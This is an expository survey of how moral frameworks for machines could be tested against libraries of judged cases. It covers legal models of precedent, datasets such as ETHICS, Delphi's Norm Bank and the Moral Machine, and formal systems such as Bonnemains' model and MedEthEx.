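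The test excludes some frameworks. A program that never breaks a promise fails on the insulin case itself. A utilitarian program with the weights d1 = 4, d2 = 3 and k1 = 5 matches the recorded verdict in that case, disclosing by 7 to 5. But without the easy remedy it keeps quiet, by 5 to 4, which the reason model forbids. The program reached the right verdict in the insulin case on different grounds from the recorded ones, and a test that compared only verdicts on the library's own cases would have missed this.

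A theorem explains why so many frameworks fit the same precedents. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) treat a decision-maker as a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of factors. They call the function monotone if a side that wins one case also wins whenever it gains factors or its opponent loses some. They prove that a case base is consistent exactly when at least one monotone function fits it. To fit a precedent, the function must give the recorded outcome in a version of the case that keeps only the court's reason and the losing side's factors. Any scheme of positive weights or ranking of duties is monotone. To fit the insulin precedent, it only has to favour disclosure when d1 is weighed against k1. Of the 24 rankings of the four duties, 12 do so.

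More precedents would rule out more candidates. Suppose the library also contains a case with all four factors in which the verdict was secrecy because of k2. Only three of the 24 rankings now pass, and the utilitarian program with k2 = 4 fails. But its designers could reply that they had underestimated the harm of overriding a considered refusal, and raise k2 to 12. The program then passes, and it gives the same verdict as the duty-based program on every combination of the four factors, so no further precedent built from those factors could separate the two.

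This overlap is expected if different ethical theories share a structure. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, draws on a view held by many philosophers that most theories can be restated as ways of weighing reasons for and against an act. On this view, a utilitarian counts consequences as the reasons and weights them by their severity. W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties that can conflict, recognised seven kinds of reason, including promises. The paper uses a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeated selection, to estimate the weights from cases whose right answers are known. These estimates may be accurate without showing whether a promise matters in itself or only through its effects.

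Some moral theories do not fit the test's assumptions. In both of Horty's models, each factor always favours the same side. Particularists deny this, since the pleasure an act gives normally counts in its favour, but perhaps not when the act is cruel. A particularist framework could therefore fail the test for a reason unrelated to the quality of its verdicts. Alcaraz and colleagues allow for some of this variation by adding considerations that strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason in a particular context.

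A utilitarian might also ask why past verdicts should bind a moral theory at all. Judges follow decisions they disagree with partly so that people can predict what courts will do, but recording a mistaken moral verdict does not make it correct. For the law, Horty answers in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons, each adding to it in response to the case before it. That is a good argument for consistency among robots in the same care home, whose residents need to know what will happen to their secrets, but it does not show that the shared ranking is right.

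### Precedent in machine ethics

Horty and the philosopher Ilaria Canavotto have begun to apply these ideas to machines. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, records a 2023 seminar at which Canavotto presented joint work with Horty and Eric Pacuit that uses the reason model to give machines moral information, and discussed a robot childminder as a possible application. The robot's norms could develop from separate decisions made by different people as situations arose, so nobody would have to write a complete code of conduct for it. Horty also co-leads a project called AXAIS with Ciabattoni and Cristinel Mateis. According to its funder, WWTF in Vienna, the project plans to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form that machines can use and explain, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

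Canavotto and Horty have also found that what a precedent requires can depend on how its facts are grouped. In an example from *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Emma asks her mother Jo for ice cream. Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has also thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo reasons that Emma tidied her room by folding her clothes, and so behaved at home, but misbehaved at school by being inattentive. Jo decides that behaving at home matters more and gives Emma the ice cream. Next, Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks his father Jack for ice cream.

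If the family's case base includes the intermediate steps, Jack must say yes, because Max has also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and Jo has already ranked behaving at home above misbehaving at school. If the case base records only the basic facts, Jack is free to refuse, because Emma's case did not involve making a bed or interrupting a teacher. Canavotto and Horty show that the basic facts can also force a decision that the fuller record leaves open.

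Trevor Bench-Capon, a researcher in AI and law, objects that the people who build legal databases often invent the intermediate headings themselves, and that judges have never endorsed them. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the areas of law he has in mind, but say they want to understand reasoning about norms more generally, including in the ethics of AI. His objection is still serious for a moral library, because whoever decides that making a bed and folding clothes both count as "behaving at home" has extended Jo's verdict to children she never considered, and that decision could determine whether a framework passes the consistency test.

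### When the precedents already conflict

Horty's original definitions assume that the case base starts out consistent. Real courts often inherit conflicting precedents, and a moral library with many contributors will probably contain them too. If the reason model were applied literally to an inconsistent case base, it would forbid every decision, because no new verdict can remove an existing conflict.

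Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops an alternative suggested by Horty, in which a decision is permissible if it introduces no new inconsistency. She proves that under this rule, even an inconsistent case base never obliges a court to decide the same case both ways. In one of her examples, people who have moved abroad want to change the country in which they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only a month there. Mrs B had also spent only a month there, but she had a permanent job and a local bank account, and she won because of the job. The two decisions conflict over whether the job outweighs the short stay.

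Mr C has a permanent job in the new country and has spent a month there, but he still owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because Mr A's case established that the job does not outweigh the short stay, and the house makes Mr C's position worse. Mrs B's victory does not help him, because nothing in her case corresponded to the house.

The check is also practical. With ten factors on each side, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons to compare. With Canavotto's shortcut, the number of comparisons depends on the number of cases instead, and is at most 150 for a library with 50 cases decided each way.

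Her rule makes a trial of frameworks more lenient on exactly the questions that divided the library's contributors. Suppose the care home's library contains the insulin precedent and also a case with only d1 and k1 that was decided for secrecy because of the promise. A framework may now decide a new case with d1 and k1 either way, since both answers repeat a conflict already in the library. Canavotto suggests that when both outcomes are permissible, a court could prefer a decision that fewer precedents defeat and at least as many support, but this comes close to a majority vote.

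Courts also resolve conflicts between precedents by asking who decided each case and when. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024) formally model this in *When Precedents Clash*, using the civil courts of England and Wales, where the Supreme Court binds the Court of Appeal, which binds the High Court, which binds the county courts. In their model, a precedent loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it has done so, or if the judges who decided it were unaware of a binding precedent. A library of moral cases has no supreme court, so its curators would have to decide whose verdict prevails when a panel of nurses disagrees with a panel of ethicists.

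### When several theories fit

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that more than one theory can fit the precedents in real courts too. His main example was *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, in which a mother was at home when a car crash killed one of her daughters and injured the rest of her family. She heard about it about two hours later, went to the hospital and suffered severe shock at what she saw there. Earlier courts had compensated people who saw such an accident or arrived immediately afterwards, but not people who learned of it later.

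Dworkin imagines an ideal judge, Hercules, who lists the principles that might explain those earlier decisions. Hercules rejects the principle that nobody has a right to compensation for emotional injury, because courts had already awarded such compensation. Two other principles fit the precedents well enough. One is that people have a right to compensation for any injury that a careless driver could reasonably have foreseen. The other adds an exception for cases in which the cost would be ruinous. Hercules must therefore use moral argument to decide which is the better principle of justice.

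H. L. A. Hart, Dworkin's main opponent, agreed that precedents run out. Unlike Dworkin, he thought that a judge without guidance from existing law has to balance competing interests, and so makes new law. On either account, somebody has to contribute a moral judgement that the earlier cases do not contain. The same is true of choosing between the utilitarian and duty-based programs, which both pass the consistency test. If the designers argue about which program is better, they will be having the dispute between utilitarians and their critics that the library was supposed to settle.

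The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks judges are often right to avoid that dispute. He describes much of the law as "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept an outcome, and perhaps a modest principle to explain it, without agreeing on a deeper theory. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a Catholic on the same panel could all decide that the robot should report the missed insulin because a life is in danger, and give no further reason. Sunstein values such agreements because they let people with very different convictions settle practical questions without giving up their beliefs. A follower of Dworkin would reply that the panel cannot tell which later cases are relevantly similar unless it has some idea of why the danger to life mattered.

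Sunstein's account fits the research commission on which Jonsen and Toulmin based their defence of casuistry. Both have the same drawback for testing frameworks, because the more successfully a panel avoids theoretical disagreement, the fewer cases it is likely to produce that distinguish one framework from another.

### Judges and language models

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models face the same problem. A judge extends patterns in past decisions to a new case, much as a language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt. For both, several continuations may fit the past equally well, and the one that fits best may be bad. For example, the most likely response to a request for an anthrax recipe could be the recipe. Developers therefore try to give models further values, just as Dworkin's judge considers justice as well as fit.

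Caputo compares Constitutional AI, in which developers write down general principles and train the model to apply them, to Dworkin's view that judges interpret the law in light of principle. He uses Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy to support alignment methods that guide a model with decided cases. The comparison is helpful for understanding how rules and cases should work together, but weaker on how past cases constrain later decisions. Most of a model's training data is text that nobody offered as a ruling. A court must also identify a relevant difference when it distinguishes a precedent, whereas a model can depart from a pattern in its training data without identifying one.

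Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether precedents guide decisions better than written rules do. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as members of two groups would: people who had seen toxic content online without being its target, and people who had also been targets. Chen and Zhang recruited 35 participants from the Reddit communities and 60 through a survey platform.

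Some participants worked from rules, reading the relevant guidelines, ticking the ones that applied and giving a verdict. Others worked from cases. For each new item, software retrieved the 15 past cases closest to it in meaning, and the participant marked each as a precedent or as not applicable. The past decisions on the precedents then determined the verdict. Chen and Zhang also had language models do both versions of the task. They measured accuracy by agreement with the verdicts already recorded for each group. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the case-based decisions were.

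| Group | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: seen, not targeted | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity: seen and targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit: Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

These large gains appear in four of the five groups, for both people and models. Chen and Zhang suggest that AmItheAsshole may be an exception because its moderators are unusually lenient, even about doubtful comments, which leaves less for precedents to clarify. In their simulations with different numbers of retrieved cases, accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten in the Games community. Results from one or three cases were unreliable.

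The gains depended on making the precedents binding. Participants who worked from cases also gave their own verdict after reviewing the precedents, which they were free to ignore. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of participants who worked from rules. In AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and the free verdicts beat the rule-based ones by 20 points. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with language models because the full set of precedents would not fit into one prompt.

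Precedent was less binding in this experiment than it is in court, because participants could set aside any past case by marking it as not applicable, without having to give a reason. The experiment therefore shows the value of letting similar past decisions determine the verdict, but it does not test the reason model.

It also does not show that a case-based framework is morally better than one based on principles. The rules were community guidelines and rating instructions, not ethical theories. The precedents and the correct answers also came from the same body of recorded decisions, so the participants and models that worked from cases had seen samples of the judgements they were trying to reproduce. A fair comparison would let a utilitarian or duty-based program use those samples to set its weights or rankings.

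## How collections of moral cases are made

Chen and Zhang could use posts that moderators and survey participants had already judged. A designer who wants to compare moral frameworks across everyday life has to build a similar set of judged cases or use an existing one. Existing collections draw on a professional body's rulings, advice columns, paid online workers, a web game and language models. For each collection, someone chose the situations, how much detail to record and whose verdicts would count. Those choices can affect which framework does best.

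### Rulings from a professional board

In 1989, the engineers' Board of Ethical Review, whose opinions McLaren used for SIROCCO, considered a problem much like the resident's secret (Case 89-7). The owner of an occupied apartment building was about to sell it and hired an engineer to check the structure, with the agreement that the report would stay confidential. The structure was sound, but the owner confided that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes and that he did not plan to repair anything before the sale. The engineer warned him that tenants could get hurt and mentioned the conversation briefly in the report, but told nobody else. The board concluded that it was unethical not to tell the public authorities.

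An opinion of this kind sets out the facts, the question, the relevant parts of the profession's code, a discussion and a conclusion. Because the verdict comes with reasons, a curator could apply Horty's reason model to it and not just the weaker result model. The facts are less detailed than the reasoning. They come from whoever submitted the case, and they identify people only by labels such as "Engineer A" and "the client". In this case, they do not show how dangerous the wiring was or whether the tenants knew about it. The board has warned readers that it may not receive every relevant fact.

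Duty-based frameworks have an advantage on these cases. The board applies a written code that requires engineers to hold public safety paramount, so a framework that ranks public safety as the highest duty will reach the 1989 verdict immediately. Anyone applying a utilitarian framework would need to know the chance of a fire and the cost of repairs, which the opinion doesn't include.

### Sentences labelled by crowds

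Several hundred opinions are far too few to train a language model, so computer scientists turned to crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues released in 2020, has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Most examples are a sentence or two long, but the commonsense part also includes stories from Reddit of up to six paragraphs.

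A year later, researchers in Seattle put the short commonsense examples into a much larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, and used it to train Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how they assembled about 1.7 million examples from four existing datasets and kept the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged.

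Most of the Norm Bank comes from a dataset called Social Chemistry, which draws its situations from the "Dear Abby" advice column, a set of very short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. A crowdworker read each situation and wrote rules of thumb about it, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am." The Delphi team then split each rule into an action ("running the blender at 5am") and a verdict ("it's rude"), with the original situation as optional context. Each verdict is therefore the judgment of a crowdworker who read a short text, without input from the people involved.

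Another source, Moral Stories, supplies 144,000 examples whose verdicts were settled before the stories were written. Crowdworkers received a norm from Social Chemistry and wrote a story with one action that followed it and one that broke it. The Delphi team labelled the first action good and the second bad. A framework that would sometimes break an everyday norm to prevent harm will lose points on these examples, however good its reasons. ETHICS records only whether an action is acceptable, so the team worded the verdicts for those examples with phrases from a list it had written itself.

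Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the work. The paper describes the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American, and does not claim that their verdicts are correct. The 92.8% therefore measures how well Delphi predicts these people's judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critical reply to the project, argues that a description of moral opinion should include conflicting judgements, whereas a system built to judge has to deal with the conflicts.

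The verdicts have also been reused more widely than a user might expect. MMLU, a widely used test of language models' general knowledge, includes a task in which the model must mark two short scenarios as morally wrong or not. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that MMLU's makers took this task from ETHICS, and that so few people labelled the examples that the task can hardly measure a general moral faculty. Because ETHICS, the Norm Bank and MMLU overlap, a framework that did well on all three would partly have been tested on the same verdicts each time.

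### What the parts of ETHICS measure

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that ETHICS cannot serve as a library for comparing frameworks, even though three of its parts are named after moral theories. Their main objection is that its creators misunderstood how the theories differ.

The deontology examples test whether a model recognises reasonable duties and excuses. In the utilitarianism examples, the model has to pick the more pleasant of two situations. The virtue examples test whether the model can tell if a character trait fits someone's behaviour. The items below are invented but follow these formats.

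| Part | Item | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | "I am the nurse on the morning shift, so I should check that residents get their tablets." | Reasonable |
| Utilitarianism | "I took my tablets at breakfast", or "I took my tablets at breakfast and felt sick until noon" | The former is more pleasant |
| Virtue ethics | "Ana repeated nothing that the resident had told her." Trait: discreet | Fits |

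A utilitarian, a Kantian and a virtue ethicist would all answer every example in this table correctly, and they could still disagree about whether the robot should tell the nurse. As Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin point out, every plausible moral theory has room for rules, consequences and virtues. A rule utilitarian follows rules but chooses them for their effects on well-being. A consequentialist can define a virtue as a trait that tends to do good, and a deontologist can define it as a trait of people who reliably do their duty. Only a virtue ethicist treats virtue as more basic than good consequences or duty. The examples in ETHICS test only whether somebody has kept to a rule, and they would have to test why the rule holds in order to test for deontology.

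Another problem with the utilitarianism examples is that they treat well-being as consisting entirely of pleasure and the absence of pain, which only hedonistic utilitarians believe. Many later utilitarians rejected that view, so a model that ranks evenings by how pleasant they are has not applied their theory.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also drew 100 random examples from each of the three parts and labelled them again.

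- They disagreed with the recorded answer on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs.
- They judged that 17% of the utilitarianism pairs and 8% of the deontology examples needed more context before anyone could answer them properly.
- They found that 18% of the deontology examples did not require any ethical reasoning, because knowing what is physically impossible was enough. (An invented example would be refusing to walk a dog because it has flown to the moon.)

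With samples of 100, these figures are rough, and the true rate behind the 19% could easily be from 12% to 28%. Philosophers are probably no better than crowdworkers at judging which of two mornings is more pleasant, so the disagreement may show that many pairs have no clear answer.

*JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, supports that reading. It has nearly 78,000 examples under the same five headings and measures annotator agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the duties that come with a role, 0.74 for commonsense morality and 0.59 for virtue ethics, but only 0.18 for utilitarianism. If two answers are equally common, two annotators agree about 89% of the time at a kappa of 0.78 and about 59% of the time at 0.18, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

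ETHICS has a reasonable defence. It was introduced to test whether models can predict widely shared judgements about matters such as well-being, duties and virtues, and a model that cannot tell a pleasant morning from a miserable one would apply utilitarianism, or any other moral theory, poorly. On this view the examples are useful and the headings are misleading. But researchers still rely on the headings. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses ETHICS to test reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and under "utilitarianism" it counts a reward model as correct when it scores the more pleasant situation higher. *MoReBench* comes closer to testing the theories themselves, because it has separate rubrics for five named theories.

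Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin would rather start from instruments such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which psychologists developed with attention to cultures outside the West. This approach makes sense for finding out what moral attitudes a model expresses, but it would not help much in comparing frameworks, because such a questionnaire does not supply cases with verdicts.

Recent models do well on much of ETHICS. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download, but none of the strongest commercial ones. It scored them using weighted F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and misses.

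| Part of ETHICS, in English | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 0.93 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.92 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.87 |
| Deontology | 0.77 |
| Justice | 0.77 |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2020, when a model got credit on some parts only if it answered a whole group of related examples correctly. The gap between 0.87 and 0.77 also does not favour utilitarianism over Kant, since neither part tests the theory named in its heading. Higher scores may not reflect moral progress either. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, cites evidence that scores on ETHICS closely follow a model's general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement as an ethical one.

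### The Moral Machine

In 2016 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The visitor chooses whether the car stays on course or swerves, and somebody will die either way. When the researchers published their results in *Nature* in 2018, they had collected nearly 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

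These cases are hypothetical, and software generated them by varying nine factors, including how many people would die, how old they were and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because the factors vary systematically, the researchers could estimate how much each one shifts people's choices, a measurement that casuists lack. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

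The Moral Machine also keeps the disagreements that ETHICS was designed to avoid. For example, the preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The sample is large but not representative, because visitors chose to take part and were mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college.

### Building a repository on purpose

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to build a library deliberately, whereas the collections described so far either took the cases that came along or mass-produced simple ones. Each case is a request to an AI system, and the verdict is about how the AI should respond. The researchers tried the method on requests for legal advice. OpenAI supported the work financially.

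The team collected 33 questions as seed cases, many of them from a Reddit forum on legal problems. They looked for questions on which people's values might conflict, whereas ETHICS avoided such questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users says that the company sells user data and runs advertisements, and asks what its legal strategy should be.

In August 2023, 20 legal experts, including two law students, met online in six small workshops. They saw the seed cases with five types of response: a warning that the request breaks the rules, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. The experts said which types they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and which features of the case, or dimensions, affected their judgment. In the case of the game company, they named its location, the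 advertisers' own data collection, whether children play, the kind of data involved and the terms of service.

GPT-4 then wrote variants of each seed case by changing one dimension at a time. A higher setting of *n* produces more variants with smaller steps between them. For example, when *n* was 3 and the dimension was the advertisers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote one case in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they also share it with the company.

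**Public judgement.** Crowdworkers see a case with five responses and rate each from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same thing. They can also correct variants that make no sense or create new ones. Feng and colleagues describe this step but report no ratings, and in an earlier draft they called it a proposed workflow.

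The method would suit the care home. Nurses and pharmacists might start from the case of the hidden heart tablets and name the danger of a missed dose, the resident's reasons and what the robot had promised. A model could then write one version with no promise, one with a promise that excludes emergencies and one with an absolute promise. Jonsen called this kind of "what if" analysis kinetics, and Truth-Teller's graders found it lacking in the program. Comparing the versions would also help to separate frameworks that treat promises differently.

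The variants need careful checking, though. In the published example, the owner originally asked what the company's legal strategy should include. All three of GPT-4's versions mention privacy or data protection, advertising rules and user consent in the question, which suggests part of the answer. If people judged a variant differently from the original, the curator could not be sure that the advertisers' behaviour was the reason. The choice of experts also limits which features vary. A panel of lawyers is likely to name legal dimensions, so a feature that matters mainly to a virtue ethicist may stay the same in every version.

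| Source | Size | Who gives the verdicts | Agreement | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Ethical Review | More than 650 opinions | A panel of engineers | No rate given | Ethical or unethical, with reasons |
| ETHICS | More than 130,000 examples | Crowdworkers and Reddit users | Divisive cases left out; kappa of 0.18 to 0.78 in the Japanese counterpart | Usually one of two labels |
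| Norm Bank | 1.7 million examples | Crowdworkers, mainly educated white Americans | Depends on the source dataset | Yes or no, or a phrase such as "it's rude" |
| Moral Machine | Nearly 40 million decisions | Visitors to a website | Disagreement kept, by country | One of two outcomes |
| Case repository | 33 seed cases, plus variants | Members of the public | No ratings reported | Ratings from 1 to 5 for each response |

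The board's opinions are the only verdicts here that come with written reasons. At its present rate, the board would need more than a century to reach 2,000 opinions.

### How construction can favour a framework

Leaving out contested cases, which seems a sensible way to get reliable verdicts, also removes many of the cases that discriminate between frameworks. Those that remain favour whichever framework is closest to common opinion. According to Jiang and colleagues, ETHICS uses uncontroversial scenarios to avoid dilemmas such as mercy killing and capital punishment, a rule that would exclude "It's over, Debbie". Suppose ten people judge each case and the curator keeps only those on which at least eight agree. All ten condemn the surgeon in the organ case, so it stays and counts against act utilitarianism. In another case, six of the ten side with the utilitarian against the Kantian, so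 the curator drops it and the utilitarian gets no credit. Cases in which almost everyone would lie to save a life also stay, and they count against a strict Kantian.

Offering only two options can exclude a framework's preferred answer. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, though rarely where safety was at stake. If the care home's library offers only "tell" and "keep quiet", the virtue-based machine cannot choose persuasion, and its second choice is scored as the framework's verdict.

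Who writes the extra options also matters. People chose them about equally often whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The 15 language models that Choi and colleagues tested chose them 41% of the time when the writer was a person and 82% when it was GPT-5. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a curator who uses one model to write options and another to apply the frameworks should check for this effect.

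A short description usually leaves out what happened earlier and how the people know each other. A few words about the past were enough to reverse the verdict of Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments. It predicted that ignoring a phone call from a friend is rude, but reasonable if the caller is a friend "with whom I just had a fight". The Moral Machine's scenarios include no earlier events, promises or relationships, and each death is certain. A utilitarian who counts lives can decide with little more information than this, but someone who believes in special duties to patients, friends or family is given almost no information about whether those duties apply.

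The language of a library can also influence the result, at least when language models apply the frameworks. Farid and colleagues tested their 13 models in six languages. Speakers of each language had supplied the verdicts for one dataset, so poor translation cannot explain why the models scored 0.75 on it in English and 0.32 in Hindi. The team then had one model explain its answers and another identify the ethical theories in the explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, and duty-based reasoning in Hindi.

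That comparison rests on a single model's explanations, and the models' poor results in Hindi suggest that weaker command of the language may account for some of the shift. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to let a model reason freely about an English library and then treat its utilitarian leanings as a finding about ethics. A curator could translate a sample of the cases, have native speakers judge them, and check whether the same framework still performs best.

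## What each framework must be told about a case

A case library holds stories, and someone has to encode each story before a framework can use it. The frameworks need different inputs, so two encodings of the same story may have little in common. The person encoding a story can also determine the verdict without meaning to.

### One story, four sets of inputs

Four of the frameworks would need the following information about the resident who hides his heart tablets.

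| Framework | Input it needs | Possible entry | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | Outcomes, with their probabilities and values | Emergency: 10% if the robot keeps quiet, 2% if it tells; a loss of 100 | A cardiologist for the probabilities; nobody obvious for the values |
| Kantian | The robot's maxim | "I will pass on a secret when silence endangers a life" | The robot's designers |
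| Virtue-based | The relevant traits, and how someone who has them would act | A kind, discreet carer would urge him to tell the nurse | An experienced carer |
| Contractualist | Each person's objections to each principle | "This principle may cost me my life" | The residents, or someone speaking for them |

Only some of these entries are matters of fact. A cardiologist can use medical records to help estimate the chance of an emergency, but not to show that an emergency is 20 times as bad as a betrayal. The Kantian entry depends on how the robot's maxim is worded. A robot that tells the nurse could be acting on the maxim in the table, or on "I will break a promise whenever I expect good to come of it". The maxim in the table would probably pass Kant's test, but the second would probably fail for the same reason as the lying promise.

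The virtue-based entry is nearly a verdict already. Once the carer has said what a kind and discreet person would do, the machine only has to repeat it. Residents can state their own objections for the contractualist, but somebody still has to judge which objection is stronger. (The factors in legal models of precedent raise the same problem, because somebody has to choose those too.)

Even people who agree on the theory and the facts can get different answers by using different scales. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a utilitarian program called JEREMY. For each person an action affects, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure, scored from +2 to −2, and one of three likelihoods, scored 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with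 the highest total.

Suppose the user enters the heart emergency as "very displeasurable" but "not very likely". Silence scores −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. Telling the nurse will almost certainly upset the resident somewhat, so it scores −1 × 0.8 = −0.8, and JEREMY recommends silence. The earlier utilitarian sum favoured telling because it counted an emergency as 20 times as bad as the betrayal, whereas on JEREMY's scale nothing can be more than twice as bad as being somewhat upset.

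### Three frameworks in one formal model

*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) defines a single format for describing cases and applies three frameworks to cases written in it. Each fact has two opposite values, such as "five people alive" and "five people dead", and a list of facts makes up a state of the world. The machine's decision, which may be to do nothing, leads to an event that changes some of the facts. Each framework then labels the decision acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

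Their main illustration is a variant of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Pushing leads to the state "man dead, five alive", and doing nothing leads to "man alive, five dead".

For the utilitarian test, Bonnemains and colleagues sort the facts in each outcome into positive and negative. One decision is better than another if both its positive facts and its negative facts are preferable to the other's. If only one set is preferable, the verdict is undetermined. Five people alive is preferable to one man alive, and one man dead is preferable to five people dead, so pushing is acceptable and doing nothing is unacceptable.

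The deontological test does not use outcomes. Every decision is good, neutral or bad by nature, and only bad decisions are unacceptable. Bonnemains and colleagues label pushing as bad and doing nothing as neutral, which reverses the utilitarian verdicts.

Their other framework is the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means to an end differently from harm as a side effect. A decision must meet three conditions:

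- Its nature is good or neutral.
- No negative fact is a means to a positive one.
- The negative facts are proportionate to the positive ones.

Pushing the man fails because the act is bad by nature and his death is the means of saving the five. Doing nothing also fails, because five deaths are out of proportion to the one life it saves. This leaves the agent with no acceptable option, which is a strange result for a doctrine that people use to work out which harms they may cause.

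The team also invented a dilemma for a military drone. The drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory when a missile heads for a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, in which case the missile harms the civilians.

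| Decision | Utilitarian | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Do nothing | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how sets of facts are compared |

The table seems to show how three moral theories differ, but the verdicts depend heavily on judgements that Bonnemains and colleagues added by hand. Their own discussion is frank about this. They had to decide:

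- which facts to include (they kept only those that the decision changes);
- which facts are positive and which are negative;
- which facts are preferable, including the assumptions that all lives count equally and that people come before goods, whatever the amounts;
- whether each decision is good, neutral or bad by nature;
- which harms are proportionate to which benefits;
- how to get from comparing single facts to comparing sets of them.

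The utilitarian test gives no verdict on the drone without the ranking of people above goods. The deontological test accepts both of the drone's options only because the team entered both as good. Double effect rules out blocking the missile only because the team entered the loss of the drone as a negative fact, which makes it a bad means to a good end, like the death of the man on the bridge. If the team had entered the loss of a machine as morally neutral, blocking the missile would have met all three conditions.

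The undecided entry in the table comes from the last item on the list. Bonnemains and colleagues judged harm to the civilians to be proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Destroying the launcher passes one of their rules for comparing sets, which requires every harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit. It fails their alternative rule, which requires every benefit to have at least one harm proportionate to it. It is hard to think of a moral reason for choosing one rule over the other.

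They left out virtue ethics, partly because one generous act does not make a person generous. A library of isolated decisions has the same limitation, since it can't show whether someone has a virtue. Still, writing the model out formally shows where each judgement enters, so other people can dispute it.

### Learning a principle from scored duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, use experts' verdicts to work out how to weigh one consideration against another. MedEthEx, which Anderson and colleagues present in the same article as JEREMY, handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

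An expert scores both options, accepting the patient's refusal and trying again, on three prima facie duties: avoiding harm, providing benefit and respecting autonomy. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Accepting the refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, which means informed and free of outside pressure and inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear. It scores +1 if the worker has doubts. Trying again always scores −1 for autonomy.

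MedEthEx uses only the differences between the two options' scores. The difference can take three values for harm, three for benefit and two for autonomy, which makes 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them, and on the same four with the options swapped, which served as examples of wrong answers.

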